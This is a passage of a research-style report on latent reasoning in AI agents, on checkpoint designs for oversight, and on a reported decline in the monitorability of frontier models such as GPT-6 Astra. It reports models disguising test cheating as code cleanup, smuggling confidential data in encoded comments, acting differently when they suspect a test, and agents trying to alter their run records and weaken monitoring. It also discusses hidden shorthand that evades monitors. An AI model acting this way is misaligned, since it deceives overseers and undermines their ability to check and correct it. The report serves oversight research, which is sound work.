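The manager fixed the written plan by changing one line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with a poem. Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's description of its hidden state mentioned the word. They changed the description so that it was about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the hidden state:

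$$\Delta = R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{original}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The push worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Changing one word in a two-line poem this way is the closest anyone has come to removing an item from a latent plan.

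Looped models can undo an edit. Wang and Reid found that each of Ouro's loops tends to rebuild the original content, so a change has to be repeated in every remaining loop. In Huginn, edits had an effect only within a window of about two loops. In 97 attempts, Huginn also never named a concept the researchers had inserted.

Replacing a whole latent state can work better. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) took a latent state from a run on one graph problem and put it into a run on a slightly different one. In one of the designs tested, this could change the answer to fit the first problem. But the replacement has to come from a run that already has the right plan. The manager would have to give the agent corrected instructions to get such a run, and she could then use it directly.

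Other edits are less precise. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) improved models' reasoning by shifting their latent states in directions that probes had identified. This might make an agent more careful in general, but it wouldn't make a specific correction, such as adding both month ends to the definition of an idle server.

She would also want to know, before making an edit, whether it will change what the agent does. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding that several of these tools, including verbalisers, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

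### Who can use these methods?

All three tools need access to the model's hidden states. A company that rents its agent from a developer over the internet normally receives only text, so it would need the developer to run the tools or grant access. It could test a written plan itself by editing a line and watching what the agent does with fake servers.

A verbaliser needs the most access, because its training starts from copies of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released verbalisers for some popular open models, but many companies use fine-tuned versions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reused verbalisers on models fine-tuned to conceal a word, and the descriptions included the word at only 14% to 27% of positions. Training a new verbaliser for each version would cost more than the audit. An auditor who has both the original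 and the fine-tuned model can instead have the verbaliser describe the difference between the two models' hidden states. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the concealed word this way for most of its test models.

Investigators examining a run months later would also need saved vectors or a way to rerun the agent exactly. For a run of a million tokens, the hidden states from a single layer take up about 8 gigabytes, at 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, while the text takes up about 4 megabytes.

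## Can latent planning be confined between written checkpoints?

A developer could combine latent and written planning by having the agent compute in vectors for a short, bounded stretch, then write its next subgoal in words before it continues or acts. The finance manager could still read and correct the subgoals, but not the deliberation between them.

Several research systems already alternate between vectors and text, though most of their designers wanted speed rather than oversight. The systems differ mainly in what makes the model start writing again.

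### What makes a model switch back to words?

The simplest rule is to allow a fixed number of latent steps between written checkpoints. *TAC-CoT* (Do, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes three latent steps and then compares two scores, one for calling a tool and one for answering. If the tool scores higher, the agent writes the tool call as text, reads the result and takes three more latent steps. Otherwise it writes its answer. On questions that needed Wikipedia searches, a model with 4 billion parameters did slightly better this way than when it reasoned in words, and it used about a sixth as many forward passes. In timed runs, it was about 2.4 times as fast.

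But this agent writes a search query, not a subgoal. A similar cloud-bill agent would write the call that fetches traffic for server 41 without writing that it was looking for idle servers. As with SIM-CoT, training uses a decoder that turns each continuous thought back into words. After training, Do and colleagues discard the decoder, though an overseer might want to keep it.

Another option is to let the model choose. In Jung, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, the agent starts each turn by picking either four latent steps or ordinary written reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to the share of turns, $f$, that were latent. In simplified form, the reward is

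$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.3f & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -0.3f & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

On one set of multi-step questions, the trained agent wrote out its reasoning in 56% of first turns but only 7% of turns from the fifth onwards. That would suit the manager, because an agent usually breaks up the task in its first turn. But the pattern didn't hold on another set, Bamboogle, where the agent wrote out its reasoning in 25% of first turns and 61% of second turns.

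Some of the token savings didn't require vectors. On tool-use tasks, the original model wrote 760 tokens on average and the hybrid wrote 117, but training the model to write less reduced the average to 156 with no loss of accuracy. On search tasks, where the reasoning was already brief, shortening the text saved at most about 10%, compared with 44% for the larger hybrid model.

Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025), in *SwiReasoning*, switch according to the model's uncertainty, and need no extra training. In latent mode, the model's next input is an average of the vectors for all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The software measures uncertainty as entropy:

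$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Suppose the model is describing a server and gives "idle" a probability of 50%, "busy" 30% and "unused" 20%. The entropy is 1.03. A few latent steps later, "idle" has 90% and the others 5% each, so the entropy is 0.39. This is lower than at the start of the stretch, so the model goes back to writing. It can return to latent mode when the entropy rises again, but only after at least 512 written tokens. A cap on the number of switches eventually forces the model to answer.

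An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 80.9% on five maths and science benchmarks when it alternated between words and these blended vectors, compared with 78.9% when it reasoned only in words and 77.5% when it reasoned only in the vectors. However, the switching rule is poorly suited to oversight. The agent writes when it is confident and switches to vectors when it is unsure, so the manager might never see a doubt about month-end traffic. There is also no limit on how long a latent stretch can last.

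Other designs mix latent and written reasoning more closely. *Token Assorted* (2025) puts compressed latent tokens and ordinary text in the same reasoning trace, and tests this on mazes, logic puzzles and maths. *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a learned gate to blend hidden states into the vector for each written token. The text stays readable, but each token's vector also carries information that the text doesn't show. Neither design requires the model to write a subgoal at any particular point.

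The most developed system for agents is HybridAgent, presented in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026). It writes a marker to enter latent mode, then passes each last hidden state through a small adapter and uses the output as the next input. It leaves latent mode when the adapter's output is closer to the exit marker than to any other token, so the model controls how long the latent phase lasts.

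Reinforcement learning is awkward here because it works by raising or lowering the probability of each choice, and the model computes its vectors without choosing among options. Zou and colleagues therefore count only the text positions, $\mathcal{T}$, in the probability of a run $\tau$ on task $x$:

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \pi(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

Each written token $y_t$ still depends on everything before it, including the vectors. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) uses the same approach. Rewards apply directly only to the written tokens, but the latent steps also change because the same network produces both.

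| System | Task | Accuracy, written reasoning | Accuracy, hybrid | Tokens or passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC-CoT (4 billion) | Questions with search | 58.5% | 60.6% | 244 down to 42 |
| TAC-CoT (4 billion) | Maths with a calculator | 68.5% | 74.5% | 110 down to 40 |
| Adaptive latent agent (7 billion) | Questions with search | 42.7% | 41.7% | 236 down to 133 |
| Adaptive latent agent (4 billion) | Tool use | 86.1% | 89.2% | 760 down to 117 |
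| SwiReasoning (8 billion) | Maths and science | 78.9% | 80.9% | Up to 79% more accuracy per token on tight budgets |
| HybridAgent (8 billion) | Finding information on websites | 32.0% | 42.5% | 36% to 55% fewer across model sizes |
| HybridAgent (14 billion) | Maths (MATH500) | 87.4% | 88.2% | 36% to 55% fewer across model sizes |

These models are small, and most of the tasks take only a few steps. The results make it plausible that an agent can work in short latent stretches without losing accuracy, but they provide little evidence about jobs that last for days.

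### A procedure with a budget

None of these systems makes the agent write a subgoal before every action. Zou and colleagues suggest, as future work, keeping tool calls and "human-facing checkpoints" in text while routine computation stays latent. A strict version might work like this:

```
context = instruction + approved plan        (text only)

repeat until the task is finished:
    take up to 8 latent steps
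    write the next subgoal and its assumptions; log them
    delete the latent state and re-read the text

    if the subgoal fails the check:
        add the reason to the context and start again

    write the action
    if the action is irreversible:
        write a commitment: exact action, target, evidence
        ask a person or a fixed rule for approval
        if the answer is no:
            add the reason to the context and start again

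    run the action and add the result to the context
```

At GPT-3's rate of about 400 heavy serial operations per pass, eight latent steps allow

$$8 \times 400 = 3{,}200$$

operations between checkpoints, and the pass that writes the first word of the subgoal adds another 400. That is about a thirtieth of Fabien Roger's limit of 100,000.

In the cloud-bill case, the agent takes its eight steps and writes "Find the idle ones (no traffic for four weeks, month end not checked)". The check compares this line with the approved plan. Because the four-week period isn't in the plan, the software shows the line to the manager, who adds both month ends. The agent then rereads the corrected text and writes its first request for traffic figures.

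Later the agent proposes to shut down a server. The commitment has to name the server and link to the message in which its owner agreed. If the payroll server's owner never replied, there is no message to link to, and a simple rule can block the shutdown. This check would work even if the agent's subgoals were misleading, because it relies on the evidence and not on the agent's account of its reasoning.

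### When the vectors outlast the checkpoint

The procedure deletes the latent state at every checkpoint, but the research systems don't. TAC-CoT adds its continuous thoughts to the context that later steps read. HybridAgent keeps the cached vectors from text, latent steps and tool results for the whole run. Zou and colleagues prove that continuing from these vectors gives the same result as reprocessing the full history.

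That is good for performance but defeats the purpose of a checkpoint. The agent might write "confirm with each owner" while its vectors carry a plan to shut down any server whose owner hasn't replied by Friday. In the next stretch it can read both, and nothing makes it follow the written plan. The text would then only describe the plan held in the vectors, possibly inaccurately. If the manager corrected the sentence, the old plan could remain in the vectors. The company could check for this by editing written subgoals in test runs and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

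Surviving vectors also break the budget. Redwood Research points out that serial depth keeps growing if a latent state continues alongside the text, however much the model writes. "Find the idle ones" might take forty tool calls. With a checkpoint before each one, the longest unreadable chain would be about

$$40 \times 3{,}200 = 128{,}000$$

operations, which is over Roger's limit. If the agent deleted its vectors each time, the chain would never get much beyond 3,200.

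Zou and colleagues tested whether an outside monitor could predict if HybridAgent's answers to 560 maths problems were right by seeing its text and tool calls but not its latent steps. A strong monitor ranked a correct run above an incorrect one with probability 0.989 for the 14-billion-parameter hybrid and 0.990 for an agent that reasoned only in text. The hybrid wrote 284 tokens per problem, compared with 497 for the text-only agent.

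This is encouraging for finding mistakes in maths. But a strong monitor can solve many of these problems itself, and no agent in the test had anything to hide. The manager also can't tell from this test whether a surviving latent plan would match the written one.

### What would deleting the latent state cost?

To confine latent planning between checkpoints, the software would have to restore the cache from the previous checkpoint and have the model reread the new subgoal from there. Deleting only the continuous thoughts wouldn't be enough, because the agent also stores vectors for each word of the subgoal as it writes. It computes those vectors while attending to its latent steps, so they could carry parts of the unwritten plan forward.

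Restoring the cache takes little computing compared with writing the subgoal. Later tokens don't change the vectors stored for earlier ones, so the old cache is still valid. The model has to re-read only the text added since the last checkpoint, and it can process all of those tokens at once.

The loss in accuracy is harder to estimate because none of these papers reports deleting the latent state at each checkpoint and carrying only the text forward. A few results give some indirect evidence.

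In one experiment, *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* replaced each latent vector with that of the nearest token (a word or word piece) in the vocabulary, rescaled to the same length. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 84.6% to 82.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 88.2% to 87.2% for the larger one. The vectors clearly mattered, because swapping in those from a different problem cut the larger model's score to 48.6%. But a sequence of ordinary tokens seems to have preserved most of the useful information, at least in maths. This is less surprising given that Zou and colleagues trained the adapter to imitate the vectors of written reasoning, and other latent models might lose far more accuracy under the same replacement.

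The experiment also suggests a compromise. A latent step takes about as long as writing a token, so an agent could write down those nearest tokens at roughly the same speed. They might read like rough notes, but people could inspect them.

Stopping a trained hybrid from using latent mode lowers its performance much more. The larger model's score fell to 78.8%, while an agent trained to reason in text from the start scored 87.4%. A developer who wants the option of going back to text should therefore keep training the agent to reason without latent mode, because it may otherwise lose that ability.

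Some agents that reason in writing drop their earlier reasoning after each tool call and keep only the actions and results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) argues that this makes the model drift and correct itself less well, because it has to work out its constraints and partial conclusions again at every turn. A five-word subgoal would probably cause the same problem unless the agent also recorded details such as its second-best shutdown order.

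Many agents already replace a long history with a written summary when they run out of context, then continue from that text alone. Deleting everything except a written checkpoint therefore seems practical, although these agents can make their summaries as long as they need.

| What passes the checkpoint | Longest unreadable chain after 40 checkpoints | Known cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text and latent state | About 128,000 operations | None, as this is how the hybrids normally run |
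| Text and the nearest token for each latent step | About 400 operations | 1 to 2 points on MATH500 |
| Subgoal only | About 3,600 operations | Unknown |

### How often should the agent write?

Limiting a model to a few latent steps per turn may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Jung and colleagues varied the number of steps, accuracy on search questions was 40.6% with one step, 41.7% with four and 41.8% with eight. However, the model has to train with the limit in place. HybridAgent had learned to choose when to leave latent mode, and when Zou and colleagues forced it to leave after one step, the larger model's MATH500 score dropped by 13 points.

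Writing very often would use up the time that latent planning saves. If the model wrote a 15-token subgoal after every eight latent steps, about two thirds of its steps would be writing. If it wrote one after every hundred, the share would be 13%. Frequent switching can also interrupt useful work. SwiReasoning did best when its model had to write at least 512 tokens before going latent again. The smallest model averaged 62.9% with that minimum, compared with 61.1% when the minimum was 64.

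Tool calls are a natural place for an agent to write a checkpoint because the model has to produce text there anyway. Suppose TAC-CoT wrote a 15-token subgoal before each of four tool calls. That would add 60 passes to its average of 42 on search questions, and the total of 102 would still be less than half of what the text-only agent used. A checkpoint at every tool call therefore seems practical on tasks like these, even if the subgoals didn't improve accuracy.

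To limit approval fatigue, software could log the routine checkpoints and interrupt the manager only when the subgoal changes or the agent is about to do something irreversible. The latent budget would still apply in between, so the agent couldn't avoid writing by putting off its next tool call.

### Would training hollow out the text?

Reinforcement learning can move work out of the text without anyone intending it. HybridAgent was rewarded for correct answers, valid formatting and using several tools, but not for latent reasoning. The model still did more of its work in latent mode as training went on.

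An agent rewarded for latent turns doesn't always shift toward them. Jung and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for succeeding with latent turns, and the latent share rose from 69% to 91% on easy trivia questions. On the harder Bamboogle questions it fell from 68% to 59%, presumably because written reasoning helped the agent answer correctly.

Requiring a written subgoal at every checkpoint would preserve some text, but that text might not be useful. If training rewards only the final result and the vectors persist across checkpoints, the agent could write "Continue with the approved plan" every time without losing reward. Rewarding subgoals that pass the check could make this worse, because the agent might learn which sentences tend to pass. Redwood Research expects such pressures to do more damage in models that can reason at length without text, since those models don't need the text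 to complete the task.

If the latent state is deleted at each checkpoint, the agent's later work depends on what it wrote there, so leaving out an important fact makes it more likely to fail. Training for good results would then favour informative subgoals, without a separate reward for openness. None of these papers tests this directly.

However, a subgoal that is informative to the agent may not be readable to the manager. With only a few words to carry everything forward, the agent might develop a private shorthand. Having another model paraphrase each subgoal before the agent re-reads it would scramble most hidden codes. Redwood Research notes that constant paraphrasing takes a lot of compute because it makes the stored cache useless. At a checkpoint, the agent has to re-read the new text anyway, so the extra compute would mostly be for the paraphrase itself.

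Even then, an agent that tends to treat silence as consent can do so again in every stretch between checkpoints and never write it down. The commitment protects the manager against this because the agent can't complete it without a reply from the owner.

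## Are frontier models already planning less in text?

The hybrids that switch between vectors and text are small research models. On September 1, 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used a latent technique in GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model it was about to release. Two days later, OpenAI published tests showing that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to other causes.

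### The report and the reaction

The technique was recurrent depth, in which a model repeats some of its layers before producing each token. The Information's source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI used recurrent depth in only part of the model. Hashim explains that repeating layers is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

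Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent.

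Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He didn't deny that Astra used loops. But he expected reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

A factor of two is small next to the roughly 40-fold increase that 40 continuous thoughts would bring. At the rate Redwood Research estimates, depth would have doubled anyway in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, so Astra may be no deeper than an ordinary model of its generation. The loops may still have contributed, because OpenAI might have used them in place of extra layers.

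Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI reported this at length.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the monitoring tests from Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. The same was generally true when it could also see the actions.

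Most of the difference arose because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so it frequently left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but not in two others. One of those two involved health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced the answer, and Astra tended to justify its answer without mentioning that influence.

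Astra's wording was sometimes vaguer too. When it cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as normal code cleanup, whereas Sol more plainly described it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. This was partly a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, and partly because Astra was worse at hiding what it did. In one test where both models smuggled out confidential figures, Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods.

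The card also contains results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before its release. The table puts the results on reasoning next to some of OpenAI's results on behaviour.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning text (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning text (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
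| Time horizon on maths with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Tried to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The rise from 16.1% to 60.9% applies to reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens on question-answering tests. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 1.7%. OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length because a model that writes less would otherwise look more controlled.

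In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Sol named the official in its reasoning anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer, so its reasoning showed a reader nothing about how it reached the answer.

AISI found that people could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but that it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. AISI also found preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning might become less readable in the later turns of a long task, which would matter for an agent working through a list of subgoals.

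### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the card, describes good alignment as the company's main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. On this view, a model that is harder to monitor can still be safer overall if it misbehaves less.

The weakest of the behavioural results is the count of serious flags, because OpenAI identified those cases by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought. If each model had seriously misbehaved in 100 of the 54,218 tasks, and the monitor had caught 73 of Sol's cases but only 34 of Astra's, OpenAI would have published the same counts. The other behavioural results in the table are more convincing because they depend on what Astra did, such as attacking a decoy, whether or not it wrote about doing so.

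Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed this suspicion 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had expressed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check helps, but it misses any suspicions that Astra didn't write down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% of runs at one setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

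OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside text that appeared to be about something else. In its most direct test, it gave Astra software tasks along with secret maths problems that normally took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always noticed the maths. OpenAI infers that the danger is mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That inference is a little too strong, because an agent carrying out a harmful shutdown might need to reason in writing about server traffic, yet never write anything harmful. In both OpenAI's and AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at evading monitors when researchers told them to misbehave.

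Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". The essay gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
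- Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

None of these involves looping, so if Pachocki is right, a model's reasoning could become harder to monitor even if its developer avoids recurrent depth.

### How much can Astra do without writing?

In December 2026, AISI brought together its results from several developers' models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

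To measure no-CoT ability, AISI gave models competition maths problems without letting them write out any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the earlier models managed about six minutes at most. Astra itself takes far less than 40 minutes to answer.

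The jump is well above the previous trend. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that horizons had doubled roughly every year. Going from six minutes to 40 takes

$$\log_2 \frac{40}{6} \approx 2.7$$

doublings, or nearly three years of growth at the old rate.

AISI had warned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. A second estimate makes it less likely that prior exposure explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the tests from *Think Fast*, which cover more than maths, and estimates Astra's horizon at eight minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all of the problems. The median forecast in *Think Fast*, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed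 seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A person might spend ten minutes working out the cloud-bill plan, including which servers to check first. Ten minutes is beyond Sol's estimated horizon on maths but well within Astra's. Neither estimate shows that the ability carries over to planning, but if it does, Astra could work out the whole plan before writing any of it. It would then write the five lines because the user wants them or out of habit, not because it needs them to plan.

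AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This is reassuring about long, continuous reasoning, but less so about an agent that reasons for a few hundred words between tool calls, because each stretch is short enough for the model to control. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models omit things in ordinary use.

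AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters all the more because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

### Architecture, pretraining or training pressure?

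Loops are an obvious possible cause of the jump in no-CoT ability. In the second estimate, Astra was much better on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups, where extra depth should help most.

The limit Pachocki gave doesn't rule out the loops as a cause of Astra's longer horizon. *Think Fast* roughly estimates that doubling a model's layers would make its horizon about six times as long. In AISI's September test, Astra's horizon was 8.6 times as long as Sol's, so depth could account for a large part of the difference if Astra were twice as deep as Sol. But repeated layers may help less than new ones, and OpenAI compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's.

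Stronger pretraining could have the same effect without any loops. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among eight. Much human writing gives a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the result well, a model has to do some of those steps internally, so a model with lower perplexity may also reason better without writing out its steps.

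OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports both explanations. Lower perplexity and some architectural changes each improved reasoning without a chain of thought. The architectural result qualifies Pachocki's emphasis in September on causes unrelated to architecture.

Training pressure is a more plausible cause of the rise in control. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant pressure on Astra by grading its reasoning directly. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. If the cloud-bill agent drafts messages to server owners in its reasoning, and its developer rewards polite, careful messages, the reasoning may become more polished too.

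Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's March 2026 study of earlier models had found the opposite. OpenAI was still looking for the cause when it released Astra. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase control.

OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" architectural changes had not caused the rise in control. That statement does not cover no-CoT ability, although OpenAI also found that the two rise together. A plausible explanation is that a model that can answer a question without written reasoning can fill its reasoning with unrelated text, whereas a model that needs the text has to use it for the question. If so, loops could increase control indirectly by making the text less necessary.

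The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for some of the change. Pretraining and architecture best explain why Astra can do more without writing, while its greater control over what it writes is best explained by reinforcement learning and model-generated data. A fair test of the loops would compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without them, as Geiping and colleagues did on a small scale with Huginn.

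OpenAI concludes in the November study that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it calls no-CoT ability and control imperfect measures of monitorability.

### What can't outsiders tell?

Pachocki's figure for depth is hard to check from outside OpenAI. It doesn't show how many of Astra's layers repeat, how often they repeat, or whether Astra's cache lets depth build up over a long run. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

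Customers also can't read Astra's raw reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has hidden chains of thought since its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make them presentable. Users may get a summary instead, but up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's tests on long simulated cybersecurity runs. OpenAI has no plans to offer the mode that stops Astra from reasoning in text, so the no-CoT results are harder for most outsiders to repeat.

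The biggest gap in the evidence is how many of an agent's subgoals now go unwritten. AISI's four tests show that Astra can do more without writing, and OpenAI's tests show that it often writes less. But AISI's tests didn't use agent tasks, and it ran out of time to test Astra's monitorability as an agent in September. The finance manager would still get a five-line plan from Astra, because the plan is part of its output, but couldn't tell how much of the deliberation behind it was ever in text.

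Some evidence suggests that the reasoning of OpenAI's agents remains informative in real use. 凤凰网科技 reports that some agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. But their reasoning was transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

### Gemini and Claude

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind has reported a decline, acknowledging that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. In one of AISI's tests, Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This awareness may lead a model to tailor its reasoning to those readers, although Argon stated it openly in this case.

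For Anthropic's models, the closest comparable evidence comes from AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. This makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, but it doesn't measure how much the model leaves unwritten. It therefore can't establish whether Mythos 5.2 or the related Claude Fable 5.2 plans less in text than earlier Claude models.

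## Will competition push developers toward latent plans?

OpenAI reportedly added loops to Astra but kept its written reasoning. Whether other developers go further will depend on what they could gain and what they expect their rivals to do. Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept readable reasoning, but each might drop it for fear of losing to the others. They single out the temptation to get similar performance at a lower cost.

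### What would a developer gain?

Suppose one run of the cloud-bill agent uses 100,000 tokens, 60,000 of them for reasoning. If latent reasoning needed a quarter as many steps, the run would take 55,000 steps, and its computing cost would fall by roughly 45%. A developer that serves a million runs a day at 50 cents each would save about $225,000 a day.

But an agent that uses latent plans should be compared with one that writes concisely. In the tool-use experiments by Jung and colleagues, training the model to write less produced most of the saving, and the vectors saved only about another 5% of the original tokens.

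Faster agents also shorten customers' waits, and looped models need less memory to reach the same score. Protection from copying is a weaker reason to switch to latent plans. Davies and Bearman note that rivals can train models on a developer's raw reasoning. But a developer can get most of the protection by hiding the text, as OpenAI does, without changing the architecture.

Developers may also fear that a rival will move first. *Why OpenAI's Astra could make AI doom harder to prevent* describes how competition may push developers to keep increasing recurrent depth. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* expects that every company, including Anthropic, would adopt latent reasoning if it meaningfully improved capabilities, once the immediate behavioural problems were resolved.

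### What holds developers back?

The main technical obstacle is slower training, since the model has to compute continuous thoughts one after another. How much this matters depends on how developers divide their computing budgets. *13 Arguments* estimates that they used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training, but that xAI seems to have spent about equal amounts on Grok 4. In later training the model usually has to generate its own text, one token at a time, so recurrence costs less there. Suppose recurrence made pretraining five times as expensive and left the rest unchanged. The total bill would rise almost fivefold under the old split but only threefold under an equal one:

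$$\frac{5 \times 100 + 1}{100 + 1} \approx 5.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{5 \times 1 + 1}{1 + 1} = 3$$

Looping largely avoids this problem, because all the words in a sentence can go through each loop together. Competition should therefore favour loops before continuous thoughts, which fits the reports about Astra. However, looping makes a model effectively deeper, so each training update takes longer. Since training runs rarely last more than six months, the model gets fewer updates, and larger batches make up for this only up to a point.

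Developers have also invested heavily in text. An agent that reasoned in vectors might need different surrounding software from today's coding agents. *13 Arguments* adds that some safety methods depend on text, such as OpenAI's practice of training models on written reasoning about its rules. The post also argues that a shift away from text is less likely because nobody had made vector-based designs work at scale when it was published. That argument is weaker now if the reports about Astra are right, though it still applies to continuous thoughts.

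Some customers will pay for readability. One user quoted in the comments on *13 Arguments* switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, because its interface made it much easier to work out good prompts. The user didn't think the model was smarter. A finance manager who has to approve each plan has a stronger reason to want readable plans.

Developers also need the text to debug their agents. Another commenter suggests having the model review its own reasoning, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here" and continue from that point. The developer would then train the model on the corrected version if the result improved. If this worked, readable reasoning would make models more capable as well as easier to oversee.

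### Two developers, three outcomes

Suppose developers A and B each earn $50 million a month from agents that plan in text. A developer that switches to latent plans loses $10 million a month because it has to rebuild its tools, finds faults more slowly and loses customers who insist on approving plans. The switch also costs the other developer $5 million, because accidents with unreadable agents make customers less willing to use any agents.

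A developer that switches alone can undercut its rival and gains $g$ million. The rival loses twice as much, because it was earning a higher margin on the customers who leave. If both switch, neither takes customers from the other. Each cell gives A's earnings first:

| | B keeps text | B goes latent |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps text** | $50,\ 50$ | $45 - 2g,\ 40 + g$ |
| **A goes latent** | $40 + g,\ 45 - 2g$ | $35,\ 35$ |

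The result depends on the size of $g$:

| Gain from switching alone | The one that switches | The one left behind | Both latent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 37 | 35 each | Both keep text |
| 8 | 48 | 29 | 35 each | Both keep text, or both switch |
| 20 | 60 | 5 | 35 each | Both switch |

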